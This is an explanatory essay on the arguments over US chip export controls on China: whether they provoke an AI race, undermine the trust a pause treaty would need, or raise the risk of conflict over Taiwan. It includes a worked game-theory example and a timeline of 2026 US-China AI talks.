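Campaigns for stricter chip controls probably make the rivalry between the United States and China somewhat worse, because the controls give China another reason to distrust the United States and to build its own AI industry. The size of this effect is unknown, since both governments had other reasons to compete. The two countries have discussed AI risks despite the controls, and in 2026 they agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Some advocates hope the controls will eventually make it possible to trade chips for limits on AI development, but neither government has made such a trade.

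Critics say that the controls provoke China into racing, that talk of beating China discourages caution in the United States, that the controls destroy the trust needed for an agreement, and that they make a war over Taiwan more likely. Someone could reject any one of these objections and still accept the others.

### Do controls provoke China into racing?

In November 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI as smart as people or smarter. Larks (2024) shared the news with other effective altruists online in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, and several were dismayed. One of them, Karthik Tadepalli, asked how an arms race differed from the export controls that so many AI policy specialists supported. Tadepalli called the controls "a declaration of hostility" and thought they were enough to start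 a race.

The argument that export controls make a race more likely is based on trade. Two countries that depend on each other's goods have a lot to lose from a conflict, and controls make them less dependent, so each has less to lose by racing. Tadepalli also thought it was hard to justify the controls without believing in a race, and concluded that their supporters must find a race acceptable. That doesn't follow, because someone can dread a race and still want the United States to be ahead if one happens.

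Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thought Tadepalli's claim was too strong but agreed that work on export controls had probably made a race worse. Effective altruists had celebrated the controls as a great success, which helped convince him that their future AI policy work would probably do more harm than good. The collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded the movement, influenced that view more.

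Jacob Davis, writing from outside the movement, made a similar complaint in his Jacobin articles, which accused longtermists of pushing a new Cold War with China. The accusation is awkward for longtermists because they consider war between great powers one of the main threats to humanity's future.

The usual reply is that China was already racing. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research center, argues that Beijing knows Washington could cut off its chips at any time. Relaxing the controls temporarily would not change that expectation, so Beijing will keep supporting its own chipmakers, and strict controls will do little to make it more determined. China's spending on chips before 2022 and its reluctance to accept H200s in 2026 both support this argument.

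But wanting an independent chip industry is different from racing to build superintelligence. In the 2024 discussion, a commenter called Sharmake saw very little evidence that China was racing toward AI that could match people at most mental tasks. Sharmake compared the commission's report to the "missile gap," the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Chinese companies are certainly competing, as they are now only months behind the American leaders, but that doesn't show whether the Chinese government has decided to reach superintelligence first. If it hasn't, American policy could still influence its decision, and provoking it into a race would be a serious mistake.

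If export controls on chips make an AI arms race more likely, safety advocates are only partly responsible, because China hawks wanted the controls anyway. The advocates' share of the blame depends on how much they influenced the policy.

### Does talk of beating China discourage caution at home?

A campaign could also encourage a race through its effect on Americans, even if Beijing ignored it. Critics fear that Americans will hesitate to regulate AI because they want to stay ahead. In September 2026 Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to set up a system of alerts about AI incidents. He also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

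Democrats use similar language. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, called restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment the "best tool we have to outcompete China" in a speech that September. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, quotes the speech and argues that "national security" is a vague cover for protecting American economic dominance. The military concerns are real, but Schumer's words show how easily they get mixed with economic aims.

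Some effective altruists blamed themselves for the commission's proposal. The commenter sapphire wrote that the movement had been "totally careless." Others pointed to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay ahead of China in building superintelligence. Habryka doubted that Aschenbrenner would have written it without the movement's ideas and the mentorship of people like Holden Karnofsky. Michael Dickens, another commenter, also disliked the commission's report but did not feel he had contributed to it.

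Dario Amodei once shared the critics' worry, warning in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen." *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, contrasts this warning with Amodei's later support for winning the race. Amodei now counts on a large lead to give American companies time for safety work, but so far they have used little of their lead for that.

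This objection applies more to how advocates campaign than to the controls themselves. A group can argue that chips would help the Chinese military without promising that controls will speed up American AI.

### Do controls destroy the trust an agreement would need?

Triolo argues that no worldwide set of AI safeguards can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that American chip policy has blocked progress toward such safeguards. As an example, he says Washington's blacklisting of several leading Chinese AI organizations makes it harder for them to take part in international conferences. In January 2025, he and the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin had argued in MIT Technology Review that nobody could win a US-China AI arms race.

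"Blocked" is too strong, because Triolo himself describes a 2025 meeting in Singapore where Chinese researchers worked on safety priorities with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and RAND, although no leading Chinese AI company attended. He also accepts, in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, that export controls are an important tool, and asks for clearer definitions and thresholds that keep up with the industry.

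*alesziegler's Quick takes*, a 2026 post on the same effective altruist forum, argued that Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200 might be good for humanity. The argument was that if superintelligence is close, the best response is an international pause, and export controls destroy the trust that a pause requires.

According to alesziegler, China would also be very unlikely to accept an agreement that left it permanently behind. Its government teaches that foreign powers humiliated the country for a century because it was technologically backward, and China has since caught up in one field after another. The remaining options are a continuing race or a pause with the same limit for both countries. Under an equal limit, the United States would have to stop and let China catch up, which might take only months for the best models.

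The controls could make Americans less willing to accept such a deal, too, because the further ahead the United States is, the more it gives up by agreeing to equality. As a possible precedent, alesziegler notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviets had roughly caught up. That fits the 1970s treaties limiting missiles. But rivals can sometimes agree on narrower rules while one is well ahead. In 1963, the two countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though the United States still had several times as many warheads.

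Someone who works on export control policy replied that China would have no reason to pause if it had as much computing power as the United States. They argued that China would prefer an agreement only if it expected to lose a race, and that a country should give up weapons as part of a treaty, not beforehand. They added that the diplomatic damage was already done, so lifting the controls would give away an advantage without winning back much trust.

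In response, alesziergler argued that the United States already had plenty of leverage over China and that trust was much scarcer. Trust can also recover. Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 the United States had granted China permanent normal trade relations. Leverage helps bring about a pause only if someone intends to use it for that purpose, and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration did when it restricted chip exports.

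*Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that the United States can both contain China and engage with it, while conceding that containment makes engagement harder in some ways. The paper's author also works on the controls.

### When would restrictions make China agree?

An example with invented numbers shows how the controls could lead to either an agreement or a more intense race. Suppose China and the United States can race to superintelligence or accept an equal pause. For each country, winning the race is worth 100 points, a pause that both countries keep is worth 50, losing the race is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0. Racing has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, no matter who is ahead.

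If China has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 36 points to it:

0.6 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 36

Signing an agreement is also risky, because the United States might cheat and win while China holds back. China would then get 20 points if there were no disaster, so being cheated is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12. If *t* is the chance that the United States keeps its word, signing is worth:

50*t* + 12 × (1 − *t*) = 12 + 38*t*

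This is more than 36 when *t* is above about 63%. Suppose China puts the chance at 60%. It narrowly prefers to race.

If the United States then restricts chips and China's chance of winning falls to 25%, racing is worth only 24 points to China, so it would sign the agreement if its trust, *t*, were above 32%. Even if the controls reduced that trust from 60% to 40%, they would give the United States leverage, because China would now prefer the agreement to racing.

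But suppose China can get back its even chance of winning by spending the equivalent of 5 points on its own chips. Racing is then worth 36 − 5 = 31, which is more than 24, so China spends the points. It would now sign only if *t* were above 50%, and with trust down to 40% it refuses, so the controls have made it race harder.

| Situation | China's chance of winning | Value of racing to China | Trust China needs to sign | Trust the United States needs to sign |
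|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 50% | 36 | 63% | 63% |
| Controls, and China cannot replace the chips | 25% | 24 | 32% | 95% |
| Controls, and China replaces the chips | 50% | 31 | 50% | 63% |

With trust at 40%, the outcome depends on whether China's leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, that they can replace the chips at a bearable cost. If trust fell below 32%, China would refuse either way.

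China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* cites conditions for economic leverage from William Norris, an expert on economic statecraft at Texas A&M University. The country imposing a restriction should need the trade less than its target does, and the target should find it hard to do without the product. The first condition seems to hold, because Nvidia is earning so much elsewhere. The second is less certain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind," but Beijing has chosen to go without most of the H200s it could have bought. Its leaders apparently think they can catch up, or that depending on American chips is worse than having too few.

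The last column of the table supports alesziegler's warning. When China is most willing to sign, the United States has a 75% chance of winning and would want to be 95% sure that China would not cheat. Controls strong enough to make China willing to sign an agreement could therefore make the United States lose interest in it.

Greater fear of disaster would help more. If both governments believed that a race had a 70% chance of ending in disaster, the United States would need only about 41% confidence in China before signing, even with its large lead. Reliable inspections would also help by making each country surer that the other was complying.

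The example leaves out companies, allies and domestic politics, and nobody knows the real values. It also treats a pause as the only possible agreement, although governments can start with easier ones.

### Should the United States negotiate first?

In the 2026 discussion, alesziegler proposed that Washington first try to negotiate an international framework with China. It would impose controls only if China refused, and would say so explicitly, as Western governments did when they linked sanctions on Russia to the invasion of Ukraine. Under this proposal, if negotiations were impossible for now, advocates should prepare for a better moment instead of trying to crush the Chinese industry.

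People in the discussion labeled their options with letters that AI strategists also use elsewhere, as AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* explains. In Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement. In Plan B, the United States builds a secure lead and uses it for safety, and in Plan C the leading company uses whatever lead it has.

Another participant answered that advocates, unlike a president, cannot try one plan and then another, so they have to guess how likely each plan is and support policies that do well overall. This participant thought that Plans B and C were much more likely than Plan A, that controls helped with both, and that easing them would hardly affect the chance of an agreement. Waiting for better circumstances could also be harmful if AI advanced quickly.

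In reply, alesziegler agreed that controls helped with Plan B but did not see how they helped with Plan C, and was not convinced that Plan A was much less likely. A hostile policy now might also spoil later negotiations. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how likely an agreement is and whether easing the controls would make it more likely.

The advocate's position is more realistic about who makes decisions, since no campaign group controls the order in which the United States adopts policies. But a group can still ask Congress to attach conditions, such as letting the president lift a chip ban if China joins a verified agreement to limit dangerous AI. China would then know how to get the ban lifted, and Americans who distrust China would still have the controls until it complied. The reported terms of the December 2026 deal on the chip bills include no such offer.

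### Could chip controls lead to war over Taiwan?

TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Triolo worries that if Beijing believed American companies were using those chips to get close to human-level AI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider. The American or Chinese government might also attack the other's data centers, through hacking or with weapons, if it feared falling permanently behind, even if it had misjudged the other's progress.

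Controls add to this danger by widening the gap that would alarm Beijing and by leaving Chinese companies with less to lose if TSMC's factories stop working. However, American companies would still use Taiwanese chips to build powerful AI even if China could buy the chips too. Selling more chips to China might make Beijing less afraid of the result, but it would not remove the motive completely.

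A less familiar argument, from alesziegler, is that governments usually reserve severe trade restrictions for pariah states such as Russia, which gives countries a reason not to invade their neighbors. If the United States restricts an important civilian technology even when China has not started a war, China has less reason to avoid starting one. The export control specialist replied that countries commonly restrict fighter jets, satellites and rocket parts without treating the buyer as a pariah. alesziegler considers AI chips more like steel or oil, which armies need but civilians use far more.

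China still stands to lose an enormous amount of ordinary trade if it attacks Taiwan, so chip controls remove only a small part of its economic incentive not to attack.

Nothing so far shows that the controls have brought war closer. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than its interest in AI chips. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Xi urged Trump in November 2026 to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. Dan Wang, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought China had already gained from the American stance on the island. Those gains might make Beijing more willing to wait, but a crisis caused by fear of American AI would probably come later, when it was more powerful.

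### What has the United States gained by trading chips?

In 2025 the American and Chinese governments used export controls as leverage against each other. China answered American tariffs and chip controls by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how the Trump administration then restricted exports of chip design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear importance for national security. The two sides reached a settlement in June.

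In July the US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales and presented the decision as a bargaining chip. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also described it as an implicit admission that China's pressure, including its control of raw materials, had worked. That month a researcher thought the administration was avoiding new limits on chipmaking equipment because it feared harming a trade deal, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Seems 'Hesitant' to Control Chip Equipment to Avoid Hurting China Talks* (2025).

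Chips give the United States leverage, but China has leverage too, and the Trump administration has used much of its own to seek trade concessions. In November 2026 the administration was still asking China to buy more farm goods, ease its limits on rare earths and release two detained Americans. Its public demands did not include slowing the development of advanced AI.

The planned 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would prevent the president from offering China those chips in return for a safety agreement. Hawks who think China should never get the chips will not see this as a loss, but advocates who support controls as leverage should be more concerned. However, the ban would also prevent him from trading the chips for soybean purchases.

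WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) casts doubt on whether hardware controls alone will stop China from developing advanced AI. If Beijing shares that doubt, it has less reason to make concessions to get the controls removed, as the worked example shows.

### How has Beijing responded?

Chinese officials have repeatedly condemned the controls while continuing to negotiate. In June 2026, after Washington tried to close what it called loopholes in its chip rules, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of damaging global supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). Chow reported that Beijing protested again in July over the chip measures in the defense bill.

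The November rule on rented computing power drew a stronger response. The next day, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to return to "consultation and cooperation." Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or Communist Party, so their reports are reliable evidence of Beijing's public position but poor evidence of its leaders' private views.

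Meanwhile, talks on AI moved forward:

| 2026 | Dispute over chips | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Washington clarifies that Chinese companies' data centers abroad need licenses | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start new AI safety talks |
| September | Washington is still licensing H200s case by case | First AI dialogue within the trade talks; agreement on a channel for AI incidents |
| November | Washington limits rentals of computing power; Beijing threatens countermeasures | The two leaders agree that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

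Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the September dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade talks. Besides the channel for incidents, the leaders agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before the November summit, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release.

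The rule on rented computing power took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, and that competition would not affect the agreement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese saw such "noises as a natural part of the relationship."

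These events count against the claim that controls make cooperation on AI impossible, but they are poor evidence that controls lead to cooperation. The May agreement came after Trump had loosened the H200 rules, as critics of the controls might have hoped, but the November agreement came just after he had tightened access to computing power. An earlier round of talks, in Geneva in 2024, took place while the Biden administration was steadily tightening the controls.

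Both governments also have reasons to talk that have little to do with trust. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. China gains time and keeps its trade truce with Washington.

The two countries have given up fairly little in their agreements so far. A warning about an accident could save lives, but neither country has to train a smaller model or let inspectors into its data centers. A mutual pause would require much more trust, so export controls might make a future treaty harder to reach even if they do little harm to today's talks.

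Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), the same day Washington's suspension of controls on the affiliates of blacklisted companies ends. If Congress has just passed the chip bills, Beijing will have to decide whether to retaliate or keep talking.

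### What do groups that want a treaty need?

PauseAI's main demand is an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign, according to the PauseAI FAQ quoted in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. ControlAI's 2024 plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years also relies on international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would still let people use current AI that is safe.

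These goals are compatible with export controls, and chip tracking could also be useful for a treaty. But each plan would restrict American companies as well as Chinese ones, while the chip bills are meant to keep China behind. The groups that want a treaty therefore have more to lose than other safety advocates if Beijing comes to see chip tracking, or AI safety in general, as an American attempt to hold China back.

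Advocates of a pause will also have to persuade the Chinese government, which has shown little public interest in one. Futurism has reported that Beijing dismissed tech billionaires' calls for an AI slowdown as "fear-mongering." China is months behind and short of chips, so it has an obvious reason to suspect the motives of a leading rival that asks everyone to stop.
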